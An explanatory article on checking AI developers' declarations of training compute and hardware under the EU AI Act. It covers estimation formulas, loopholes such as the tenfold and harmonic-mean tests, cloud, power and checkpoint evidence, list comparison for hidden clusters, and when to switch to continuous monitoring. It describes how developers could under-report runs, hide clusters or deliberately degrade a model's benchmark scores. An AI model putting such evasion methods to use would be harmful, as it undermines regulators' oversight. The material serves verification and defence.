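# When to stop checking past AI compute and training declarations and start continuous monitoring

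## What is declared, and the two ways of checking it

Governments that regulate advanced AI systems have come to rely on a single measure, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers train a model by running it over very large amounts of data on accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that training compute makes a good legal trigger because it rises with a model's performance, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can verify it afterwards. It is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. The article treats the threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, since compute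 is only a rough guide to how harmful a model might be.

Regulators seldom measure any of this themselves. They rely on declarations, in which developers and data center operators state which chips they own, which sites they run and which models they have trained. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, argues in its brief *Verification of Frontier AI* that such self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks. A regulator can check old declarations for errors and omissions, or it can monitor computing as it happens. Few regulators have the staff to do both thoroughly, so at some point they have to shift effort from one to the other.

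### Correctness and completeness

Take an invented developer that notifies the European Commission of one training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the level at which EU law begins to treat a model as a possible systemic risk. The developer explains that 10,000 H100s worked on the run for 90 days. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training. If the cluster reached 40 percent of that peak (an assumption, like the other numbers in this example), the total comes to

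10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

So the figure is plausible, and an inspector with access to the developer's records might be able to confirm it. But the year had another 275 days, enough for the same chips to complete three more runs of the same size. The developer may have used them for inference (answering users' requests) or to train a second model that it didn't declare. It may also own chips that it has never mentioned.

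A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it omits nothing the developer should have declared. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, similarly divides non-compliance into under-reporting the compute of a known model and failing to report a large training run at all. An inspector who doubts a declared figure can start from the declaration. An inspector who suspects a missing run has to work out what the hardware did from what it could have done, because checking the declared run, however carefully, won't reveal the missing one.

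The gaps worth finding are material omissions, which are undeclared items big enough to alter the regulator's decisions. An undeclared second run above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would be material, but an undeclared experiment of 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of that threshold, would not, because it would change nothing that the regulator does.

Retrospective verification means checking declarations about past activity against records, physical evidence or other sources. Continuous monitoring means collecting evidence about computing as it happens, with gaps too short to hide a violation that matters. The difference is partly one of degree, and larger clusters require shorter gaps. At the rate assumed above, 10,000 chips take about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, while 100,000 chips take about three. A weekly snapshot would catch the smaller cluster at work but could miss the larger one,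 unless the instrument kept a running total. Monitoring provides no evidence about the time before it was installed, so for that period the regulator depends on whatever records survive.

### Chips, models and runs

Declarations cover things that age in different ways, and this does much to settle which old errors a regulator can afford to leave behind.

Chips and sites are a stock. A developer still owns in January whatever it owned in December, except what it sold or scrapped, so a mistake in the count carries forward. Suppose the regulator stops examining the past on 1 January and puts flawless meters on every declared site, but 10,000 accelerators are in a building that nobody declared. The meters will never register them, and by the arithmetic above, the hidden cluster can complete four training runs of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP each year for as long as the hardware lasts. The accelerators will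 also be missing from the opening inventory, the verified count of chips and sites from which monitoring starts, so every later reconciliation will be checked against a total that is too low.

A training run, by contrast, is a one-time event. If the developer understated a run in 2024 by half, the false figure gives the developer no computing power in 2027. Its next large run will again need chips and weeks of time, and monitoring will detect that run if the chips are in the inventory. Only legal liability and the resulting model outlast the old run.

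A trained model does not wear out, and anyone who holds the file can copy it, but it falls further behind the largest models over time. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that pace held, a model that matched the largest in training compute at its release would, two years later, have used between a sixteenth and a twenty-fifth as much as the largest. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They would have inspectors concentrate on models at or near the frontier while others build defences against the rest. This is a reason to care less about an old undeclared model each year, but not to forget it, because a model that could help someone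 attack a power grid can still do so after larger models appear.

An error about a past run usually stops mattering once the run is over, but it can matter again if the model is trained further, because EU law counts cumulative compute. Suppose a developer declares that a model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train when it really took 9 × 10²⁴, then uses another 2 × 10²⁴ to improve it. The true total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, but the declared total is 8 × 10²⁴, which is under it. Monitoring only the new training would not expose the difference. An undeclared run can also be a sign of a worse problem. If the declared hardware could not have performed the run, there must be other hardware that is missing from the inventory.

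A regulator that can thoroughly check only one kind of past declaration should therefore check the one about chips. That declaration may also be the less sensitive of the two. Baker and colleagues point out that a full declaration of how a company uses its computing would include its most valuable secrets, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training code, whereas a declaration of what it owns is much less useful to a competitor. A list of data centers could give a foreign power targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger.

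### Four things to verify

Baker and colleagues adapted their scheme from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses for its own work. Their text is a working paper from the research organisation RAND, without formal peer review as yet, and they wrote it mainly with treaties between states in mind, though the party under inspection can equally be a company. It concerns large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end AI chips at work over several months. Within that scope they break verification into four subgoals:

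1. Declared uses are accurate: the developer really did the training or inference that it claims.
2. Declared uses have the required properties: for instance, the model passed a compulsory safety test, or the training data contained no prohibited biological sequences.
3. Declared clusters have no undeclared uses.
4. No undeclared clusters exist, whether in a building of their own or inside a known data center.

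If all four hold, no large-scale violation is possible. In the invented case, accuracy concerns the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, undeclared uses concern the remaining 275 days, and undeclared clusters concern the chips that the developer never mentioned. The required properties are separate from accuracy, because a developer can accurately declare something forbidden and hope that nobody notices.

A developer that wants to hide a violation needs to defeat only one of the four checks, and will choose the one where detection is least likely. Suppose, for illustration, that an inspectorate has a 90 percent chance of catching a false report, a non-compliant model or an undeclared use of a known cluster, but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster. Against a developer that knows these odds, its overall chance of detection is about 20 percent. Baker and colleagues add that a developer might combine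 a modest amount of unreported work at a declared site with a modest hidden cluster, so that neither is large-scale alone. They suggest allowing a margin for this, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall one.

The argument applies to any switch to continuous monitoring. Better instruments at declared sites make undeclared use of those sites harder to hide, but they don't help locate a cluster somewhere else. If a regulator funds the instruments by giving up the search for hidden hardware, it strengthens three parts of the verification system and neglects the one that was already weakest, so a determined violator is no more likely to get caught than before.

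### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the most developed body of law applying these ideas, though it applies only some of them. Its main unit is the general-purpose model, which can perform a wide range of tasks. When a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, Article 51(2) presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with systemic risk unless the provider can show otherwise. Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because they think the present one covers older models that probably pose no such risk, and that a regulator with limited capacity does better to examine the ten or twenty most advanced models.

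*Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. The notice must include the information that demonstrates this. If nobody notifies the Commission of a model with systemic risk, the Commission can designate it as such, but only if it learns of the model in some other way.

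*Article 53* (European Commission) requires providers to keep technical documentation up to date and hand it over on request. Erben and colleagues note that this documentation must cover the computational resources used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. *Article 91* (European Commission) gives the Commission the power to demand these documents and any further information it needs to judge compliance, and providers can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. *Article 92* (European Commission) lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, evaluate a model if the answers fall short or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The evaluation can include access to source code if necessary. It can show what a model is able to do, but it gives at best indirect evidence of how much compute the developer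 used.

All of these checks happen after the fact or on request. Articles 52, 53, 91 and 92 establish no regular audit of computing and no standing measurement in data centers. A broader clause in *Article 89*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the AI Office may take "the necessary actions to monitor" a provider's compliance, but that is different from monitoring the activity of its accelerators. The same article also allows outsiders to prompt an inquiry. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is open to firms that build products on someone else's model and suspect an infringement.

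The four articles also don't require an inventory of chips, even though an old error in the hardware stock does the most lasting damage. Providers have to account for models and the runs behind them. Erben and colleagues discuss two measures that regulators could introduce, a register of large clusters and identity checks on cloud companies' big customers. They consider it unclear whether the current Act authorises such identity checks or access to cloud companies' data.

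The Commission has had power to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, a year after providers had to start complying. The AI Office can now request documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission says that fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover and that it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice", with the formal powers in reserve.

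The EU soon used these powers. It sent the first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Mondaq, one group of requests covered the safety and security of models, their evaluation by outside experts and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither group was about the amount of compute, so the EU has a working process for asking questions after the fact but has not yet publicly used it to check a compute declaration.

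The US federal government once went further on hardware. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for a model, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts as the first in force anywhere. The order also required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. Cloud companies were to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models on their machines and to report the training. These duties covered the stock of chips as well as the models, but they required only reporting, not ongoing measurement. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

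State legislatures have addressed part of this subject. California's governor vetoed an early bill, SB 1047. The state's later SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, which officials can examine afterward. Neither provides for ongoing measurement of computing. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses frontier AI.

### When notice should reach the regulator

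The two-week limit in Article 52 leaves a good deal open, since it can run from the moment when it "becomes known" that a model will cross the threshold. A developer's knowledge grows by stages. Erben and colleagues identify six points at which the law might expect a notice, and stress that the timings are approximate and vary between companies. (Their study is the work of outside experts and does not state the Commission's position.)

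| Possible notification point | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate model size, maximum compute available | Very high uncertainty |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough model size, amount of data, preliminary training plan | Compute estimates still very uncertain |
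| Scaling experiments (small trials that predict how the large run will behave) | 2–6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | The method may still change |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, committed hardware | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | Large resources already committed |
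| End of training | Typically after 2–6 months | Exact final compute | Too late to prevent anything |

They favour notifying the regulator when the developer commits resources to the run. By then the developer has finished its trials and can estimate the total compute with confidence, but it has not begun to use the bulk of it, so the regulator can still act. They date this moment inconsistently, putting it days to two weeks before training in the table, one to three weeks before in one passage of their summary, and three to four weeks before in another. The difference matters to a regulator that needs a month to assemble a team. They also recommend a fuller submission when training ends and another when the model is final, because a notice sent before the model exists contains little that would help anyone judge its risk. For the same reason, a provider would struggle at this early stage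 to use its right under Article 52 to argue that its model is harmless.

When a developer gives notice also affects how a regulator can check it. Erben and colleagues would expect a developer at the commitment stage to know the number and type of its chips, the efficiency it expects from them, the shortest and longest planned duration and the likely completion date, so a notice with those details is a forecast. If the invented developer had announced 10,000 H100s for 80 to 100 days, a regulator with access to the site could have compared the announcement with events from the first day. If the notice arrives after training, the regulator can compare it only with records.

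Advance notice still depends on the developer's willingness to give it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a possible safeguard. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power would confirm the notice before granting access to a large cluster. A developer that gave no notice could not then rent a large cluster. The safeguard is weaker where the developer owns its data centers. Erben and colleagues likewise say that any check relying on cloud companies loses value when the developer and cloud company are closely integrated or belong to the same firm.

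Their preferred moment depends on training happening in separate runs, each with a beginning. Some developers may move to continuous training, updating a model without a break, so that compute accumulates with no single decision behind it. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty should then arise when a provider commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. Where one company builds on a model another company trained, they would require notice as soon as it is reasonably certain that the original and additional compute will together exceed the threshold.

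## Checking past declarations for errors and omissions

An inspector checking a past training run would normally start with the declared figure, because the developer can explain how it reached that figure. The inspector would then look for omissions, relying on traces that the developer left with other people.

### What belongs in the figure

An inspector has to know which operations count before recalculating a developer's total. For the EU, the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025) specify most of them. In the annex on compute, the Commission counts all operations that contributed to the capabilities of a model that may carry systemic risk, including fine-tuning and the generation of training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all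 100 counts. Failed experiments and safety evaluations do not count, nor does training a "teacher" model whose outputs the developer uses to train another. Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable synthetic data altogether, so two people can calculate different totals for the same run without either making a mistake.

The Commission accepts any estimation method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure and documents its assumptions. A provider that honestly reports 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used almost 1.29 × 10²⁵, well above the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

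### Calculating the compute twice

An inspector can estimate training compute from the hardware or from the model. The hardware formula multiplies the number of chips (N), their peak speed (H), the length of the run in seconds (L) and the utilization (U), which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieved:

C = N × H × L × U

The model formula needs only the number of active parameters (P) and the number of training tokens (D), the word fragments into which developers divide text:

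C ≈ 6 × P × D

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the chips perform about six operations per parameter: about two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only these active parameters count.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, makes a good example because Meta published most of the inputs. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active. The Stack, a technology news site, reported more than 15 trillion training tokens. Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula, which implies about 15.6 trillion:

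6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once. Most of Llama's training used passages of about 8,000 tokens, but about 5 percent used passages of 131,000. A detailed count that includes this computation comes to 4.06 × 10²⁵ operations, so the simple formula's result is only about 6 percent too low.

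For the hardware side, Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page with Meta's figures for the whole model family, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. NVIDIA puts the chip's peak at 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. With 40 percent utilization, which is an assumption here, the total is

30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

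That is about 16 percent above the simple model estimate. The duration is also plausible. Erben and colleagues report that Meta used 16,384 chips, so 30.84 million chip-hours would take 78 days, which is within the two to four months that large runs usually take.

Whether the two estimates agree depends heavily on the utilization. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 percent, and across that range the same chip-hours yield estimates from 2.2 × 10²⁵ to 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could make its two estimates match by choosing a convenient value. They may also match automatically, because engineers often calculate utilization from the model. NVIDIA's formula divides the operations that the model requires by the number that the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time. Multiplying the result by chips, peak speed and time therefore gives the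 model estimate again. An inspector should ask for the chip-hours and the logs of training speed separately, and calculate the utilization independently.

The number format also matters. An H100's peak speed is twice as high in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. If a developer used 8 bits but declares 16, an inspector who assumes a typical utilization will underestimate the compute by half. If a developer mixed formats on the same chips, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format, which may overestimate the compute.

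Specialists disagree about which formula to prefer. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, recommends the model formula where possible because utilization is hard to estimate. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware formula for regulation because developers guard chip counts less closely than model designs, and a cloud company may be able to confirm the counts. These recommendations suit their different purposes. Epoch AI works from papers published by developers who mostly had no reason to deceive anyone, whereas a regulator needs inputs that somebody else can check. For instance, an inspector can count the parameters in a model file but cannot tell from it how many tokens the model was trained on.

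### How much under-reporting can pass

Even honest estimates from the two methods can differ by up to a factor of 2, according to Erben and colleagues, whose comparison of 23 models shows a typical difference of about 1.4. The factor of 2 comes from Epoch AI, which compared a few models, found no difference above 1.7 and concluded that estimates "tend to be within a factor of 2". That sample was small and its developers were cooperative, so it is a weak basis for a firm limit.

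Erben and colleagues propose treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. For smaller gaps, the regulator could still ask the developer to justify its estimates and disclose the inputs. The table shows what the tenfold test would miss. It assumes that developers of different models all declared 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold, and that the inspector's estimates were perfectly accurate. The figures are illustrative, except that the second row uses the true size of Llama 3.1 405B.

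| True compute (FLOP) | Declared compute (FLOP) | Gap | What the inspector can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 2 times | The choice of method could explain it |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 4 times | Grounds for questions, but below the tenfold test |
| 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 times | Grounds for questions, but still below the test |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 12.6 times | Evidence of non-compliance |

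So a developer could hide three-quarters of a run the size of Llama's, avoid the rules for systemic risk and stay below the tenfold limit. If the inspector's estimate is too low by a factor of 2, a declaration could understate the truth almost twentyfold and still pass. The absolute error that can pass the test also grows with the size of the model. For a true total of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, understating it by a factor of 2 leaves 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP unreported, enough for 15 runs at the EU threshold.

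Erben and colleagues also suggest combining the two estimates by taking their harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the smaller number. This could help a dishonest developer. Suppose its accurate hardware records imply 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it gives false model details that imply 5 × 10²⁴. This sixfold gap passes the tenfold test, and the harmonic mean is 8.6 × 10²⁴, which is under the threshold. A regulator would do better to ask for the inputs whenever the estimates differ by more than a factor of 2, and to use the higher estimate until the developer explains the difference.

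### Records that other people hold

An inspector who compares two estimates that both use the developer's numbers can catch a careless lie, but not one that keeps the numbers consistent. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this and note that direct verification would require access to the hardware. Without that access, the inspector can look for records that the developer did not write.

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company has billing and performance records that show how many accelerators the customer had, for how long and how they were connected. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks suggest a large training run. But billing records give only an upper limit on the run's size, because the invoice would look the same however heavily the chips were used. The hypothetical developer with 10,000 H100s for 90 days could have performed at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations,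 two and a half times what it declared. If the cloud company kept measurements of data traffic between the chips, they narrow the range.

A customer can't easily alter a cloud company's accounts, but it can divide its work among several companies so that no single account shows the whole run. The cloud company could also falsify its own records, especially if it belongs to the same group as the developer. Another obstacle is legal, because about three-quarters of data centers are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for data to prove compliance. This would let honest developers clear themselves but would not expose dishonest ones, who would not ask for the data.

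Electricity use provides another check on a declaration. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect that measuring the energy reaching a data center reasonably accurately would give a fair approximation of the operations performed there, although coarse readings may reveal only large violations. For Llama 3.1 405B, 30.84 million chip-hours at 700 watts come to about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, before cooling and other equipment. The 700 watts is the chip's rated maximum, so this figure restates the chip-hours in a different unit and is not a third independent estimate. A developer that understated the hours would understate the energy in proportion. The energy figure in the EU's technical documentation also comes from the provider and may be an estimate.

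The electricity company's meter readings are better evidence because, unless the developer generates its own power, it would need help to falsify them. A monthly bill shows the whole site's consumption but doesn't separate training from inference. More frequent readings can help date a training run. Meta's engineers, in a passage quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison, describe power swings of tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of chips start, stop or pause together.

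Checking benchmark scores requires no access to the developer's records. A language model's error on unseen text falls smoothly as training compute increases, and that error helps predict scores on standard tests. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating compute from the scores as a spot check on models whose declared compute is well below the threshold. However, developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, and Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as examples. A small model may also have learned from a much larger teacher model, whose training the Commission excludes. An unexpectedly high score is therefore a reason to examine the records, but not proof of an error. A low score is even weaker evidence, because the developer could deliberately make its model perform badly.

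### Saved checkpoints

The most detailed evidence about an old run comes from the training process. Developers save checkpoints, copies of the model's parameters at intervals during training, so they can resume after a hardware failure. If they also keep the data and code, an inspector can start from one checkpoint, repeat the recorded steps and check whether they produce the next one.

Two proposals from 2023 developed this into a method of verification. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips store occasional snapshots of a model's parameters and that developers keep enough information to show how they produced each one. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large stock outside the system. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud then worked on ways to prove which data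 went into a model. A model temporarily fits the data it has just seen unusually well, so a snapshot should show traces of the batches that came shortly before it. They also had the developer commit to the run's random seed in advance, which makes it harder to invent a false training history afterwards.

Nobody can add such a commitment to a finished run. If an old run lacks one, the inspector can still test for the temporary fit, but only if the developer kept the right checkpoints and the data.

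Later researchers have extended these ideas, but important parts are still missing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe an inspector who re-runs part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets. They call the requirement for such a facility "a tall order". In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an open research problem, and Erben and colleagues noted that the technology for Shavit's full scheme did not yet exist. Compute is also a limit, since repeating 1 percent of Llama's training would take 3.8 × 10²³ operations, or about 11 days on 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization.

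A successful re-run can be strong evidence that the declared run happened as described. That still leaves the question of what the same chips did for the rest of the year. (Work that developers record under rules agreed beforehand is easier to replay.)

### Unexplained time on declared chips

Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did and inspectors verify the entries. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to allow a violation. An inspector can try the same calculation for a past year if enough logs survive.

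The invented developer's 10,000 chips were available for 3.65 million chip-days in the year, and the declared run used 900,000. If reliable logs show that inference used another 2.5 million, 250,000 chip-days remain, equivalent to 25 days on the whole cluster. In that time the chips could perform 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations at 40 percent utilization, which is too few for a run above the EU threshold, but at 60 percent they could perform 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is enough. The inspector can therefore rule out a hidden run only by assuming the highest technically plausible utilization, even though an average would be reasonable for estimating a declared run.

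The calculation also assumes that the inference records are true. A developer could describe training as inference, so the inspector would want to check the claimed amount of inference against customer traffic or revenue.

### Comparing lists to find missing clusters

Undeclared clusters don't appear in any of the developer's accounts. To find them, an inspector can compare the declarations with independent records, such as chip makers' sales, building permits, power contracts and cloud companies' customer accounts. Wasil and colleagues add customs data, which might show more accelerators entering a region than its declared sites could need, and banks' reports of suspicious payments. Satellite images and identity checks on cloud customers can also provide leads.

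Each list of clusters will have gaps, but the overlap between two lists helps to estimate how many are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose 40 clusters appear in chip sales records, 30 appear in power contracts and 24 appear in both. The inspector has seen 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different clusters. Of the 30 in the power contracts, 24 (or 80 percent) were also in the sales records. If the sales records contain 80 percent of all clusters, and not just of those in the power contracts, the total is

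40 ÷ 0.8 = (40 × 30) ÷ 24 = 50

About four clusters are therefore missing from both lists. Even if the estimate's assumptions hold, a standard formula gives a 95 percent margin of error of about five either way, so there may be no missing clusters or as many as nine. The estimate also counts clusters rather than chips, so it doesn't show whether the missing sites are too small to matter or include a large one that could be a material omission.

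The estimate depends on the lists being independent, meaning that being on one makes a cluster no more likely to be on the other. Real lists often miss the same clusters. If there were another 20 clusters whose owners bought chips through unrecorded resales and generated their own electricity, they would have no chance of appearing on either list. The lists and their overlap would not change, so the estimate would still be 50, although the true total would be 70.

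The problem is less extreme when some clusters are just easier to notice than others. Suppose there are 50 large clusters, each with a 90 percent chance of appearing on each list, and 50 small ones, each with a 20 percent chance. On average, each list will contain 55 clusters and the overlap will be 42.5, so the formula gives about 71 clusters instead of the actual 100. Most of the overlap consists of large clusters, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

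If the inspector can tell large clusters from small ones, estimating them separately helps. The estimate is 45 × 45 ÷ 40.5 = 50 for the large clusters and 10 × 10 ÷ 2 = 50 for the small ones, which corrects the total. But the estimate for small clusters depends on only two matches. It would be 100 with one match and 33 with three.

Missed matches cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If the same cluster appears under its operating company's name on one list and a property company's name on the other, the inspector may count it twice. Missing three of the 24 matches in the original example would raise the estimate from 50 to 57. A developer could create such confusion deliberately, so inspectors should match addresses and equipment as well as company names.

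An inspector can use a third list to check whether two others overlap more than chance would predict. Even three lists can't account for clusters that could not have appeared on any of them, so the inspector should choose sources that depend on different people and different stages of a cluster's life. For example, sales records and customs entries may both miss a chip that changes owners inside a country. Electrical permits are less likely to fail for the same reason as sales records.

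### Whistleblowers and interviews

People who worked on a run or a hidden cluster can know things that no list contains. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could help with all four of their verification goals and need little new technology. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

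A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. In an invented example where each person who knows has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that somebody will is 64 percent with 50 people and 18 percent with 10. Large projects are therefore harder to keep secret, but a developer may tell only a few employees about the whole project. Engineers who see only their own part may not realise that the company left the training run out of its declaration.

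EU rules that protect people who report breaches of EU law already apply to the AI Act. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators consider whether these rules are sufficient for staff at AI developers and cloud companies. Wasil and colleagues would go further and offer rewards, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three whistleblowers who reported that the investment bank Merrill Lynch had misused customer funds received $83 million after a $415 million settlement. Rewards also give people a reason to make false or exaggerated claims, so an inspector should ask for details that other records can confirm.

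Wasil and colleagues point out that a determined developer or state might stop employees from contacting the inspectorate. Regular in-person interviews would give employees a chance to speak without having to make the first contact. Inspectors can also question several people separately about the same months and compare their answers on cluster size, failures and dates. Consistent answers are not conclusive, because staff may have rehearsed them. Baker and colleagues warn that better lie-detection technology would be open to abuse.

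### Evidence that disappears

All these checks become harder with time. Developers delete logs and checkpoints to free storage, and each copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Erben and colleagues note that hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips, which makes complete logs for individual chips unwieldy, so they would let developers submit averages instead. Averages are practical, but if a developer then discards the detailed logs, nobody can check how it calculated them.

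Employees change jobs and forget dates. Companies sell old chips, sometimes through several intermediaries, so an inspector who finds a chip in 2027 may not be able to tell where it was in 2024. A developer can lose evidence in the normal course of business, so a missing log does not prove that it had something to hide.

Comparisons suffer more than individual records. Suppose a check needs a chip log, a cloud invoice and an engineer who remembers the run, and each has an independent 70 percent chance of remaining available from one year to the next. After two years, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one is left, but only a 12 percent chance that all three are. The inspector will probably still find something, but may have nothing to compare it with. (The survival rates are invented, and a real regulator would have to measure them.)

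EU law allows some of this delay. The Commission gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. A developer that finished a model in mid-2024 may therefore complete its documentation three years later. The Commission also accepts that some information about these older models' training data may be unavailable or disproportionately hard to retrieve, and asks providers to disclose and justify such gaps.

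A regulator can save some of the evidence by asking first for what is likely to disappear soonest, which means chip logs, checkpoints and interviews with departing staff. Permits and customs entries can wait, because public offices will probably still have them in five years.

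## Deciding whether another check of the past is worth its cost

An inspector who has checked a developer's logs, invoices and site lists without finding anything can check them again, and may catch something the first pass missed. But a second pass takes about as long, and the people doing it can't run monitoring equipment in the meantime. EU law doesn't specify how many passes are enough, but a small probability model helps inspectors decide whether to do another. The numbers in the model are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

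### What a clean round reveals

Call one complete pass a round, and call the round clean if it uncovers no material omission. The model needs three numbers:

- p is the chance, before any checking, that the developer has made a material omission (here 20 percent).
- b is the share of omissions that this kind of check can't find, however often the inspector repeats it (30 percent).
- d is the chance that one round finds an omission that is findable (50 percent).

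An omission can survive n rounds in two ways. It may be in the blind spot, with probability b, in which case it always survives. Otherwise it is findable and escapes each round with probability 1 − d, so it escapes all n rounds with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. A developer with nothing to hide always passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an omission exists after n clean rounds is

p[b + (1 − b)(1 − d)ⁿ] ÷ ((1 − p) + p[b + (1 − b)(1 − d)ⁿ])

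To illustrate the formula, suppose 2,000 of 10,000 developers have a material omission. Of those omissions, 600 are in the blind spot and 1,400 are findable. Each round catches half of the remaining findable omissions.

| Clean rounds so far | Developers still passing | With a findable omission | With an unfindable omission | Chance that an omission exists | Chance that the next round finds one |
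|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,400 | 600 | 20.0% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 9,300 | 700 | 600 | 14.0% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 8,950 | 350 | 600 | 10.6% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 8,775 | 175 | 600 | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Very many | 8,600 | 0 | 600 | 7.0% | 0% |

After three clean rounds, there is still an 8.8 percent chance that the developer is hiding something material. A fourth round has only a 1 percent chance of finding an omission, because more than three-quarters of the remaining omissions are of a kind the check can't detect. More rounds of the same check can't bring the risk below 7.0 percent.

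The model leaves out false alarms, treats every round as equally thorough, and covers only rounds that find nothing. If a round finds something, the inspector should start again with a higher p, since a developer that left out one cluster may well have left out another.

### The blind spot

An inspector who ignores b will become far too confident. If b is 30 percent, five clean rounds leave a 7.4 percent chance of an omission, but an inspector who treats b as zero would put that chance at 0.8 percent.

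Repeated checks can share blind spots because they usually draw on the same evidence. If a developer's false figures agree with one another this year, they will still agree next year. A cluster missing from both the sales list and the power list won't appear when someone compares the lists again. Similarly, when a search team at sea keeps finding nothing in one area, it becomes more likely that the wreck is somewhere else.

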